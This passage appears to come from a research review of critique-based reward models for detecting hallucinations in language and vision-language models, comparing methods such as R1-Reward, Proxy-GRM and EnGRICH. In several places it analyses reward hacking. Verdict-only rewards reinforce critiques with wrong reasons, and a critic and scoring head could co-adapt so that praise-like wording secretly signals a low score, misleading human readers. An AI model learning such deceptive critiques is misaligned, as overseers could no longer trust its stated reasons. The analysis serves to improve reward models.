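*Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a text-only experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of including a critique, and the critique helped. The system, HaluSearch, answers factual questions by tree search. A language model proposes several possible next sentences and extends each into full answers. A reward model rates these answers from 1 to 5 for hallucination, and the search continues from the sentences with the best ratings.

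Cheng and colleagues trained two versions of the reward model. Both write the rating as text, so neither has a scoring head. For an answer y, one version learns to predict the rating r directly, and the other learns to write a critique c first. Their training objectives are

log P(r | y) and log P(c, r | y) = log P(c | y) + log P(r | c, y)

GPT-4 wrote the ratings and critiques with access to the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that HaluSearch answered correctly with each reward model.

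| Language model | Reward model | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rating only | 42.6 | 45.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Critique, then rating | 46.2 | 50.0 | 7.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | Rating only | 40.4 | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Critique, then rating | 42.8 | 50.5 | 8.5 |

The version with critiques did better in all six comparisons. It was trained on fewer examples (38,000 against 52,000), so a larger dataset doesn't explain the advantage. On TruthfulQA it also did better than GPT-4 used as a reward model that gave only a rating, which scored 47.5% with Llama and 45.07% with Qwen.

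Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the TruthfulQA and SimpleQA figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions in each test. With that many questions, the largest gain, 10.5 points, is about two standard errors, and the 4.5-point gain on the same test is less than one standard error.

These percentages also measure the answers the search produces, not how well the reward model detects hallucinations. A reward model can help the search a good deal by catching a few bad sentences early, but it can help very little if the language model never proposes a correct one. That is probably common on SimpleQA, where Llama gets only 3% right without the search.

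The critiques helped least on SimpleQA, the only one of the three tests that supplied no training questions. They added 0.35 points there with Llama and 2.0 with Qwen. One explanation is that the critique model learned facts or common errors from GPT-4's critiques that are useful mainly on similar questions. Another is that critiques help a model use what it already knows. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the question is whether people in medieval times could easily catch unicorns. The model already knows that unicorns are mythical, so it only has to apply that fact.

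There are no images in any of this, so no critique had to draw on a photograph.

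## Training the critique by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on whether the critiques it writes lead to the right verdict, whereas supervised training only teaches it to reproduce reference critiques. The model writes several critiques of the same preference pair, a rule rewards those whose verdict matches the label, and training makes the rewarded critiques more likely. This step needs only the label, not a reference critique.

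### One group of four critiques

*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares critiques of the same pair of answers with one another. Suppose a generative judge is given both kitchen answers and samples four critiques. Answer A is labelled as better, and a correct verdict earns a reward of 1.

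| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. "Both are right about the laptop and cups, but there is no vase. A is better." | A | 1 | +1 |
| 2. "The laptop, cups and vase are all there. A is better because it is shorter." | A | 1 | +1 |
| 3. "B is better because it also mentions the vase." | B | 0 | −1 |
| 4. "Both are accurate, but B gives more detail." | B | 0 | −1 |

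The advantage measures how much better a critique did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Training raises the probability of the tokens in critiques 1 and 2 and lowers the probability of those in 3 and 4. If only critique 1 had reached the right verdict, its advantage would be 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four verdicts were the same, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the pair. The method therefore can't teach the judge to detect a hallucination that it never catches, even by luck.

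Critique 2 gets the same advantage as critique 1, although it says the vase is there.

### R1-Reward's reward and its stability

For the judge in *R1-Reward*, which reasons before its verdict, Zhang and colleagues combine three terms into one reward:

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 or 0. The result term is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and the format term is 1 if the output has the required layout. Zhang and colleagues added the consistency term because the judge's reasoning sometimes supported one answer while its verdict was the other. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, checks whether the reasoning and the verdict agree.

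With the correct layout, a right verdict earns 2.0 if the reasoning supports it and 1.5 if the reasoning contradicts it. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 either way. If the consistency bonus were added regardless of the verdict, a wrong verdict with matching reasoning would earn 1.0, so the judge could gain by arguing for its wrong verdicts. The bonus does not require the reasoning to be true, however. Critique 2 earns the full 2.0 because it argues for A and chooses A.

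The other changes are meant to keep training from collapsing. Zhang and colleagues started from Reinforce++, an algorithm that limits each update using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The limit does not apply when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large. In one of their examples, a token's probability rises from about 0.00005 to 0.90, a ratio of nearly 20,000. With an advantage of −1, this token alone contributes a loss of about 20,000. They therefore cap the ratio at 1,000 before computing the loss. The loss is constant above the cap, so the token no longer affects the update.

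The second problem comes from scaling the rewards. Unlike GRPO, Reinforce++ compares each reward with the whole batch. If 255 judgments in a batch receive a reward of 1 and one receives 0, the failure gets an advantage of about −16. Zhang and colleagues set any advantage beyond ±3 to zero. When rewards are 0 or 1 and p is the share of right verdicts, a wrong verdict has an advantage of −√(p / (1 − p)), which falls below −3 once p exceeds 90%. The filter then discards every mistake in the batch, so the judge learns nothing from its remaining errors.

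Even so, the filter seems to help. Without it, the hallucination score was 77.5% instead of 85.7%, and without the cap on the ratio it was 77.4%. With neither change, training collapsed and the judge produced garbled text. Supervised training alone reached 72.3%, so more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning depended on using both changes. The effect is smaller when the general group, which probably contains about 300 more hallucination pairs, is included: removing either change then lowers the combined score by 4 to 5 points. Each figure comes from a single reported score, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

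### Learning to reason without writing the reasoning

A judge could gain from this training in two ways. Writing the critique could help it judge the pair at hand, or practising critiques could improve the trunk so that it judges better even without writing. Wang and colleagues tested both possibilities with UnifiedReward-Think, which they trained in three stages from an existing judge called UnifiedReward:

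1. In the cold start, the model imitates GPT-4o's reasoning on 5,000 pairs of generated images, to learn the format.
2. In rejection sampling, the model writes its own reasoning about a much larger set of pairs, and training continues on the outputs that end in the right verdict.
3. The pairs it got wrong go to GRPO, with eight samples per pair and one point each for the right format and the right verdict.

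The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench after each stage, in per cent. In the last row, the fully trained model gives its verdict without writing any reasoning.

| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnifiedReward | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 |
| UnifiedReward, GRPO on verdicts without reasoning | 77.8 | 59.1 | 65.5 |
| After the cold start | 76.0 | 56.7 | 65.2 |
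| After rejection sampling | 77.6 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| After GRPO with reasoning | 78.1 | 72.7 | 66.0 |
| The same model, verdict only | 77.9 | 70.5 | 65.4 |

Training with reasoning raised the hallucination score by 14.6 points, and 12.4 of those points remained when the model scored without writing out its reasoning. The other 2.2 points are within sampling error, whether the score covers all 749 hallucination pairs or only 448. Writing out the reasoning also raised scores on three tests with generated images and videos by 0.6 to 0.7 points each. It may well help, but most of the improvement in detecting hallucinations came from the training.

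GPT-4o's descriptions of images are unlikely to explain the gain. The cold start used no pairs of answers about photographs, and the hallucination score fell slightly afterward. The score rose only when the model began to learn from its own successful reasoning.

It is less clear that the model had to practise reasoning to improve this much. GRPO on verdicts alone gained only one point, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that a model doesn't learn the underlying reasoning from final answers. But that version seems to have skipped rejection sampling, and GRPO is poorly suited to a judge that outputs only a verdict. If such a judge picks the wrong answer 95% of the time, all eight samples will be wrong in about two-thirds of groups, and it will learn nothing from those groups. Ordinary supervised training on the label doesn't have this problem. *BaseReward* used it to train a judge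 that outputs only a digit, and that judge scored 77.2% on hallucination, though it started from a different model.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge that chooses between two answers is right half the time by guessing, whereas a faulty solution to a mathematics problem rarely arrives at the correct answer because so many answers are possible. *EnGRICH* argues that verdict rewards therefore reinforce unreliable critiques. For example, if a judge notices in 40% of its critiques that the vase is missing and guesses in the rest, 70% of its verdicts are right, but it missed the error in 43% of the critiques that are rewarded.

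The problem is less serious over many pairs. In this example, a critique that catches the error always earns the reward, while a guess earns it half the time, so training still favours checking the photograph. Training goes wrong when a bad reason predicts the labels better than the judge's reading of the images does. If "the shorter answer is better" gives the right verdict on 80% of the training pairs and the judge's reading does so on 75%, the rule about length earns more reward, and the judge would learn to write critiques like number 2.

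Wang and colleagues argue that a correct verdict from their model does indicate sound reasoning, because the model scores each answer on several dimensions and adds up the scores. Adding them up ensures that the verdict follows from the scores, but not that the scores reflect the image. Suppose the judge gives both kitchen answers 8 for accuracy, but for clarity gives 9 to A and 7 to B. It will choose A without detecting any error about the vase.

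In one output from R1-Reward, the question is how many members of a science club went to the zoo fewer than two times. Both answers correctly say 19, and the judge chooses the second because its explanation is more detailed. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but in the kitchen example the same preference for detail would favour the answer that mentions the vase.

Wrong labels make matters worse, because the reward then goes to critiques that defend the worse answer. R1-Reward's reinforcement learning data probably contain many wrong labels, since they consist of pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label on its first attempt. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o with greedy decoding, so it probably disagreed with the label on all three attempts for most of these pairs. Some of the pairs will be hard, and others will be mislabeled.

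When Zhang and colleagues drew 15 judgments per pair from R1-Reward, nearly every pair had at least one right verdict among them. Because there are only two choices, 15 coin flips would include the right verdict 99.997% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for their suggestion that the model has the potential to classify every pair correctly.

### Testing the criteria on a second model

The judge in *Rationale Matters*, called Proxy-GRM, writes a rubric, assesses both answers against it and then gives a verdict. During training, a second model, the proxy, receives the rubric and tries to reach the right verdict too. The judge's reward is

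reward = accuracy + proxy + 0.5 × format

The accuracy and proxy terms are +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The idea is that a good rubric will help another model, while one made up to justify a guess will not.

The proxy receives the image, the question and both answers along with the rubric, although the paper describes it as using "only the rubric as evidence". It can therefore reach the right verdict by checking the image, or by chance, however poor the rubric is. The rubric can also reveal the verdict, because the judge writes it after seeing both answers. For example, the judge could include the criterion "penalise any mention of flowers", and the proxy would choose A whether or not the image contained a vase. The rubrics printed in the paper are more general, with criteria such as avoiding fabrication.

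The table shows how much each stage of training contributes to Proxy-GRM's lead over R1-Reward on hallucination. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs if the hallucination group has 448 pairs, which also seemed to be its size for R1-Reward. The third column combines the two groups that contain hallucination pairs.

| Judge | Hallucination | General | Both groups | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
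| R1-Reward | 85.7 | 63.8 | 74.4 | 64.8 |
| Proxy-GRM, supervised training only | 87.5 | 57.3 | 71.8 | 62.8 |
| With reinforcement learning, no proxy | 92.4 | 61.8 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| With reinforcement learning and the proxy | 93.1 | 68.5 | 80.3 | 60.3 |

On the hallucination group, the proxy adds 0.67 points, or three pairs. Supervised training on 10,000 examples alone put the judge ahead of R1-Reward on this group. The judge's reference critiques came from Qwen3-VL-235B, a newer model than GPT-4o, and the developers kept only those that reached the right verdict. The training data also include RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, which supplied some of the test pairs. Any of these could explain the high starting point. Imitating critiques may therefore do much less harm than the results with GPT-4o's critiques suggested.

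The proxy helps mainly on the general group, where it adds 6.6 points, so it may help more with hallucination than three pairs suggest. Across both groups it adds 3.8 points, about two standard errors if the two judges' errors are independent.

But that gain comes from the best of several proxies. The developers trained four versions, on 2,500 to 10,000 examples, and chose between them using the final judge's benchmark results. Without a proxy, overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 72.2%. With the proxies, from least to most training data, it was 74.6%, 75.2%, 72.8% and 73.2%, an average gain of 1.8 points. Much of the spread may be noise, since it is hard to see why a proxy trained on 7,500 examples should be so much worse than one trained on 5,000.

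The same uncertainty applies to the paper's finding that proxies with only supervised training work better than those trained further by reinforcement learning (75.2% against 73.4%). The paper's explanation is that rewarding only verdicts weakens the link between a model's reasoning and its conclusion. This explanation fits the problem with critique 2, but the 1.8-point gap is smaller than the one between the proxies trained on 5,000 and 7,500 examples.

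Giving the rubrics to other models provides some of the clearest evidence that they contain useful information. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 40.0% overall with rubrics from the untrained 7B model, 66.4% with rubrics from the judge trained without a proxy, and 66.8% with rubrics from the judge trained with one. Reinforcement learning and the supervised stage before it therefore account for nearly all of the improvement, although the rubrics may also help by hinting at the verdict.

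On reasoning pairs, Proxy-GRM scores 4.5 points lower than R1-Reward, a loss that the paper calls a less pronounced gain. Reinforcement learning without the proxy lowered the judge's own reasoning score by 3.5 points, and adding the proxy recovered only one of those points.

### Matching critiques to human reasons

*EnGRICH* compares the critique with points that a person might have made. Its developers trained text-only judges on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which came with human critiques. A language model turned each human critique into a list of key points, and a rubric generator learned to write such lists for new pairs. A verifier then labels each point as matched, missing from the judge's critique or stated incorrectly. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's score is

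q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

This is an F1 score with precision m / (m + e) and recall m / (m + u + e). A misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does because it reduces both precision and recall. The judge receives a reward of 1 + λq for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, where λ sets the weight of the critique.

Suppose the list for the kitchen pair has two points: both answers describe the laptop and cups correctly, and B invents a vase. Critique 1 matches both points, so its q is 1. Critique 2 gets the first right and the second wrong, so its q is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. With λ = 1, the four critiques earn 2, 1.5, 0 and 0. *EnGRICH* subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.125, 0.625, −0.875 and −0.875.

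Training now reinforces critique 2 less than critique 1, but still makes it more likely. Its advantage turns negative only when the rest of the group scores higher. If the other three critiques were all like critique 1, the mean would be 1.875 and critique 2's advantage would be −0.375. The method therefore mostly corrects bad reasons on pairs that the judge already gets right. The developers withhold credit from wrong verdicts so that the judge can't earn rewards for good-looking critiques that lead to the wrong answer.

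*EnGRICH* also deals with groups in which every verdict is wrong. The judge receives one of its failed critiques, along with the key points and their labels, and revises it without being told which answer is better. If the new verdict is right, the revised critique replaces the failed one, so the group now includes a correct verdict to learn from. For the kitchen pair, the labels might show that the critique misstated the point about the vase.

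The table gives the average percentage accuracy over seven text benchmarks for judges built on two language models. RM-NLHF, the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, rewards similarity to human critiques.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| GRPO on format and verdict | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

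EnGRICH scored about three points higher than verdict rewards with both models, and led on every benchmark. It also improved the critiques. Among the Gemma judge's correct verdicts, 17.1% came with a critique that matched at most half of the human's core arguments, compared with 25.8% when the developers removed q from the reward. GPT-5.5 compared the critiques with the human's arguments. Some of the mismatched critiques may be sound, since a critique can include a real fault that the human left out.

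The human critiques may not fully explain the higher accuracy, which also seems to depend on continuing to train the rubric generator. When the developers stopped training the generator after it had learned from these critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 66.7%, slightly below the judge trained with GRPO on verdicts. The full method keeps training the generator alongside the judge, and on the 48,000 pairs without human critiques it rewards key points that separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

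Using the method for images would be harder. Human critiques can teach a rubric generator that invented objects matter, but the generator still has to detect that a new photograph contains no vase. If it misses this, the rubric will lack the point that separates critique 1 from critique 2, or even reward the critique that praises the vase. The human-written reasons in *MM-RLHF* would be an obvious starting point.

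### Applying the method to a scoring head

R1-Reward, UnifiedReward-Think, Proxy-GRM and the EnGRICH judges all compare two answers and give the verdict as text, so their results are only indirect evidence about critique-then-score models. A critique-then-score model is given one answer at a time, so its critique can't contain the excuse in critique 2, that A is shorter than B.

A scoring head could provide a finer reward than a verdict. Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and the model samples four critiques of answer B. Three catch the vase and lead to a score of −0.7 for B, while the fourth praises it and leads to 1.9. If the reward is the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss, the first three critiques receive −0.11 each and the fourth receives −0.91, giving advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. A critique that misses the error but leaves B just behind A would receive less than one that puts B far behind,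 whereas a verdict reward would be the same for both.

Training the critique by reinforcement learning would bring a new risk if the head trained with it. The critique only has to move the score in the right direction, and the head can learn to respond to any wording. The model might come to write "detailed" in critiques of answers it predicts will lose, and the head might learn to lower the score when that word appears. The ranking would be right, but a person reading the critique would take it as praise. Keeping the head fixed while the critiques train would limit this risk, as would checking the critiques against human reasons, as *EnGRICH* does.

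## When the critic itself misreads the image

Reinforcement learning can reward a critic for catching invented objects, but it can't restore details that the critic's image encoder has lost. The critic usually has the same kind of encoder as the model whose answers it judges. If both encoders turn a bright patch of wallpaper into vectors that resemble those for flowers, the model will describe a vase and the critic will confirm it.

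Writing more doesn't help in that case. Let v be the image vectors together with the question, y the answer and c the critique. The model computes c from v and y, plus some randomness in sampling, so the critique adds no information about the photograph:

p(vase in photograph | v, y, c) = p(vase in photograph | v, y)

Lost details may not be the whole problem, though, since VL-MDR improved greatly on hallucination pairs with its encoder frozen. Even when the vectors contain the details, a critique can fail in several ways.

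### Four failures

| Failure | Critique | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed detail | Of B: "Right about the laptop and the cups." | B loses nothing for the vase |
| Invented error | Of A: "There are three cups, not two." | A loses points for a true statement |
| Agreement with the answer | Of B: "Rightly mentions the vase of flowers." | B may gain from its own error |
| Ignored critique | Of B: "There is no vase on the table." | B still scores 1.8, against 1.5 for A |

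If answer B mentions a vase that isn't in the photograph, a critic that agrees with B may have misread the photograph from the start, or it may have read it correctly until B mentioned the vase. A developer can find out which happened by asking the critic to list the objects on the table before it sees B. If the list has no vase, the wording of B changed the critic's judgement.

Misleading text does lead vision-language models to wrong answers. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Slower Isn't Truer*, wrote three multiple-choice questions for each of 5,000 images. One was about something plainly visible, one contained a misleading cue, and one opened with false premises. Average accuracy over more than 50 models was 81.9% on the plain questions, 55.4% with the misleading cue and 45.0% with the false premises. Some of the drop may be due to harder questions, since the three questions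 for each image were about different things.

Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models on identical questions. They took three models trained to reason at length and the chat models they came from, and measured the margin between the right option and the best wrong one. Misleading text generally reduced this margin more in the reasoning models. A critic also reads misleading text when a description includes "a vase of flowers behind it", a false premise about the photograph. But these models were answering questions, and an instruction to look for faults might make them less likely to accept a false premise.

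### When a critique lowers accuracy

A small model shows how these failures affect the ranking. Suppose the critique of B catches the vase with probability h, and the critique of A invents an error with probability f. If the score simply follows the critiques, A wins when only B's critique reports an error and loses when only A's does. Otherwise the answers tie and a coin flip decides. The probability q of a correct ranking is then

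q = h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = ½ + (h − f) / 2

With h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, q is 0.75. Missed details and invented errors lower q equally, so making a critic more likely to report errors helps only if h rises by more than f. A tendency to agree with the answer lowers both h and f. If h fell to 0.4 and f to 0.05, for example, q would be 0.675.

The formula doesn't include how well the model judges pairs without a critique. If the head follows the critiques, accuracy falls to 75% whether the same trunk could have ranked 80% or 95% of pairs correctly without writing anything. The critique model's low hallucination score in *BaseReward* is consistent with a head that follows critiques, if those critiques favour the right answer about two-thirds of the time, though the score could have other causes.

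Combining the two judgements can beat both. With the same h and f, only B's critique reports an error on 54% of pairs, only A's does on 4%, and the critiques tie on the other 42%. Let the critiques decide when they differ and the direct judgement decide the ties. If t is the accuracy of the direct judgement on the tied pairs, the overall accuracy is

0.54 + 0.42t

If the direct judgement is as accurate on ties as elsewhere, t is 0.80 and the combined accuracy is 0.876. But most ties occur because the critique missed the vase, and a direct judgement from the same image vectors is likely to miss it too. If t were only 0.60, the combined accuracy would be 0.792, slightly worse than direct judgement alone. Adding the critique improves accuracy only if t is above about 0.62. A critique is therefore most useful when it fails on different pairs from the direct judgement, which is hard to achieve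 when both depend on the same encoder.

### Long reasoning and the image

Writing could also lower h directly if the model relies less on the photograph as its text grows. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from, on five tests of perception and hallucination. All eight did worse than their starting models. On four of the tests, models trained by reinforcement learning alone did better than those that first learned to imitate written reasoning.

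They then varied the length of the reasoning in five models. One method computed the average difference between a model's internal states during long and short reasoning, then added a multiple of that difference to the model's states. Accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the reasoning got longer, and it peaked at a shorter length on hallucination tests than on mathematics tests. Leaving out the content of the reasoning also lowered accuracy, so some written reasoning seems to help.

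Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 questions includes 500 on perception. On these, the six 7B models wrote an average of 90 to 188 tokens, about as much as a critique. The two that wrote the most, at 163 and 188 tokens, scored 55.7% and 59.2%, while the other four scored 60.3% to 63.3%. Those two were also the only 7B models with a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so length may not be the cause of their lower scores. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain any models under controlled conditions and that all their models share one backbone.

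In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on the image, accuracy peaked before the reasoning was complete, then fell by more than two points, cancelling most of the earlier gain.

GPT-5 also classified the errors of one model, Vision-R1, attributing 55.2% to misreading the image and 33.1% to faulty logic. Stopping the reasoning earlier could apparently have corrected 59% of the misreadings, or 32.4% of all errors. This figure exaggerates the harm of continuing, because an error counts as correctable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier point. A model guessing at random among four options at five points would be right at least once 76% of the time. The two-point fall is better evidence of harm. Showing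 the image again at four points in the reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Later work has found that written reasoning can also hurt performance on other visual tasks. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, tested 14 ordinary vision-language models with and without it. Reasoning before answering lowered average performance by 4.8% on counting objects and 4.6% on locating them, but raised it by 6.1% on mathematics. Their 12 tasks also included hallucination, but they don't list it among the losses.

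Jin and colleagues found that reasoning models made remarks such as "Let me double-check the image" less and less often as their output went on, while they expressed doubts about the logic most often in the middle. When the researchers hid important details behind mosaics, the models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer. A critic that behaved this way would write that it was unsure about a visual detail and still return a score.

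The problem seems to persist in newer models: *Remember-R1* (August 2026) still treats "visual forgetting" as a key weakness. But it doesn't necessarily affect reward models, since UnifiedReward-Think did at least as well on hallucination when it wrote out its reasoning as when it gave only a verdict.

### Whether lost attention is the cause

Liu and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both blame a loss of attention to the image. The share of attention on the image vectors falls as reasoning continues, and in one of Tian and colleagues' examples it falls almost to zero. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which hallucinated words are concentrated late in the text and where visual attention is low.

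Some of this decline occurs simply because the text gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image vectors and 100 text tokens, the image would receive 91% of it. After another 900 text tokens, the image would receive 50%, even though each image vector would still get as much attention as each text token.

Other experiments suggest that the amount of visual attention is a poor guide to errors. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) found no statistically significant drop in total visual attention when models hallucinated. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe an example in which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers that the cricket bat in a photograph is under the batter's body. The model's attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

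Cao and colleagues also looked for layers where the model still favoured the right answer. On questions the model got wrong, the layer with the smoothest pattern of attention over the image gave the right answer 43% of the time. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a coin flip between "yes" and "no" would be right half the time.

Where a model directs its attention within an image may matter more than how much attention it gives the image overall. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) found that attention moved between regions of the image in correct descriptions of relations but stayed on similar regions in wrong ones. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) kept the total attention to the image fixed and changed only its distribution, which corrected 36–47% of a selected group of errors. Even ideal attention corrected only 49–60%, so something else must also have contributed.

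A critic can also misread an image while looking at the right place. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) uses questions about absent objects that resemble something in the image. When the question also contained a false premise, attention to the look-alike object during the answer was 17.4% higher than without the premise. In the kitchen example, a critic could look straight at the patch of wallpaper and still call it a vase of flowers, so an instruction to look more carefully might not help.

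### Grading the critiques

To estimate h and f, a developer has to grade the critiques separately from the scores. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 4,471 responses to more than 500 kinds of task, most of which involve images. GPT-4o wrote a reference critique of each response, using the correct answer and a list of criteria. The model under test decides whether the response is correct and writes its own critique. GPT-4.1 then grades this critique from 0 to 10, with the reference critique's grade fixed at 8.

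| Model | Correct verdicts (%) | Critique score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 90.0 | 7.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 | 8.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.4 | 6.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.9 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.8 | 6.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7 | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.6 | 5.40 |

Across the 18 models that Zeng and colleagues tested, better critiques go with better verdicts, with a correlation of 0.70. But this mostly reflects the difference between strong and weak models. Eight models have verdict accuracies between 80.6% and 83.4%, yet their critique scores range from 6.47 to 8.22. A correlation between models also can't show that a good critique leads to a good verdict. That would require comparing a single model's verdicts after its good and bad critiques.

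Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model for several of the reward models compared earlier, has the lowest critique score of all 18. It still gets 77.7% of verdicts right, so it may often reach the right verdict for poor reasons. The low score may also just reflect short critiques, since Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 favours longer ones. They use this to explain why the 32B Qwen model outscored the 72B one.

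The F1 score in *EnGRICH* penalizes padding. If a critique makes two claims and they match the two points on a human checklist, its F1 is 1. Adding six claims that match nothing lowers it to 2 × 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.4. This could be too harsh on a critique of a long description, where some unmatched claims may be true and useful.

### Testing whether the score follows the critique

A good critique doesn't help if the scoring head ignores it. One way to check is to edit only the critique and see whether the score changes. *Judging the Justification* (2026) is about text and tests methods for grading rationales, but its edits would suit this purpose. One edit replaces the evidence with invented details, another removes the main reasons, and a third reverses the verdict but keeps the reasoning. Missing reasons were the hardest fault to detect. For answer B, a critique with that fault would not mention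 the vase.

A developer testing an image critic could also vary the photograph. Suppose answer B scores −0.7 with the critique "there is no vase" and 1.9 with "the vase is right". The developer then edits a vase into the photograph, and the scores become −0.5 and 2.0. Changing the critique moves the score by about 2.5, while changing the photograph moves it by 0.2 at most. In this invented example, the head relies almost entirely on the text, so its accuracy will be close to q. The opposite pattern would mean that the critique has little effect on the score.

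The image reward model in *MM-RLHF* scored more accurately when given human reference critiques, so its scoring head responds to the critique text. A stricter test would give it false critiques and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Checking with an object detector

A separate vision tool can supply information that the critic's own encoder has lost. In *VL-GENRM*, Zhang and colleagues use an object detector to prepare the training data:

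1. A weak vision-language model answers a question about an image, to produce a plausible wrong answer.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in that answer, and the detector lists the objects in the image. If the answer names something the detector didn't find, it becomes a losing answer.
3. A stronger model checks the remaining answers with the help of the detector's list. The developers replace any that are roughly correct with a good answer in which they have changed some of the objects.
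4. A strong model, also given the detector's list, writes a critique of both answers.

For kitchen answer B, the detector would find the laptop and the cups but no vase. The check wouldn't detect an error if the answer put the cups on the wrong side, because it compares only lists of objects. The detector can also miss a real object, and a correct mention of that object would then count as a hallucination.

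The table gives accuracy on the VL-RewardBench hallucination subset, in per cent, for two starting models.

| Training data | Qwen-VL-7B | InternVL-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked pairs | 70.1 | 77.2 |
| Checked pairs | 78.2 | 76.6 |
| Pairs with descriptions of the image | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Pairs with critiques | 78.5 | 80.4 |

Checking the pairs raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 8.1 points but not the InternVL model's. Adding critiques to the checked pairs raised accuracy by a further 0.3 points for Qwen and 3.8 for InternVL. The standard error of such a difference is about 2 points if the errors are independent, so even the larger gain is uncertain. Training the Qwen model for two more rounds on critiques it wrote itself added another 5.1 points.

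The detector is used only during training, so the finished model has only its own image vectors when it scores a new answer. Running the detector on each new answer would remove this limit, at least for objects.

### Describing the image first

In the same experiment, descriptions of the image lowered accuracy by 17.8 points for Qwen and 9.2 for InternVL compared with checked pairs alone. Zhang and colleagues think the descriptions repeated and reinforced errors from the answers.

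That result doesn't settle whether a description would help if the model wrote it before reading the answer. In *VL-GENRM*, the input already includes the answer when the model starts to write. If the developer first supplied only the photograph and the question, the model couldn't copy the vase from answer B into its description, but it could still misread the photograph.

It could also produce more invented errors. A short description leaves things out, so the critic might mistake a real spoon beside the laptop for a hallucination when an answer mentions it. Both h and f would rise, and accuracy would improve only if h rose more. A follow-up question about the spoon alone would correct the critic's mistake.

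### Checking one claim at a time

Splitting an answer into claims makes it harder for a critic to overlook the vase, but it also gives the critic more chances to invent an error. If each check wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time, an answer with ten true claims has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

A critic can rank answers more accurately if it reuses its checks of the claims they share. Suppose answer A makes ten true claims, and answer B repeats them and adds a vase that isn't in the image. The critic catches the vase 80% of the time, and the answer with fewer rejected claims wins, with a coin flip for ties. If the critic checks the shared claims separately for each answer, it ranks the pair correctly 77% of the time. If it checks each distinct claim once and uses the result for both answers, any mistaken rejections of the shared claims cancel out, and it ranks the pair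 correctly 90% of the time. A critique-then-score model processes the answers separately, so it doesn't get this gain.

Some of the best results in reducing hallucination come from training data labelled in this way, such as RLAIF-V. Zhang and colleagues' phase-wise self-reward paper lists results on AMBER, a test that asks for descriptions of images. Of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentions, 7.8% aren't in the image, and training on RLAIF-V lowers this to 2.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting answers, because the original model had none of the extra data.

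Tian and colleagues try to keep a model's reasoning tied to the image by inserting true and false statements about the image at several points in the reasoning during reinforcement learning. They reward the model for telling the statements apart. Their model outperformed strong baselines by 2–4% on average. It answers questions, but the same reward could train a critic to keep checking the image while it writes its critique.

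### Scoring phrases without writing a critique

A score for a whole answer can hide a single false phrase. Suppose a detector gives nine supported phrases 0.31 each and the false phrase about the vase 0.14. The average is 0.29, close to that of a faithful answer, but the lowest phrase score still reveals the error.

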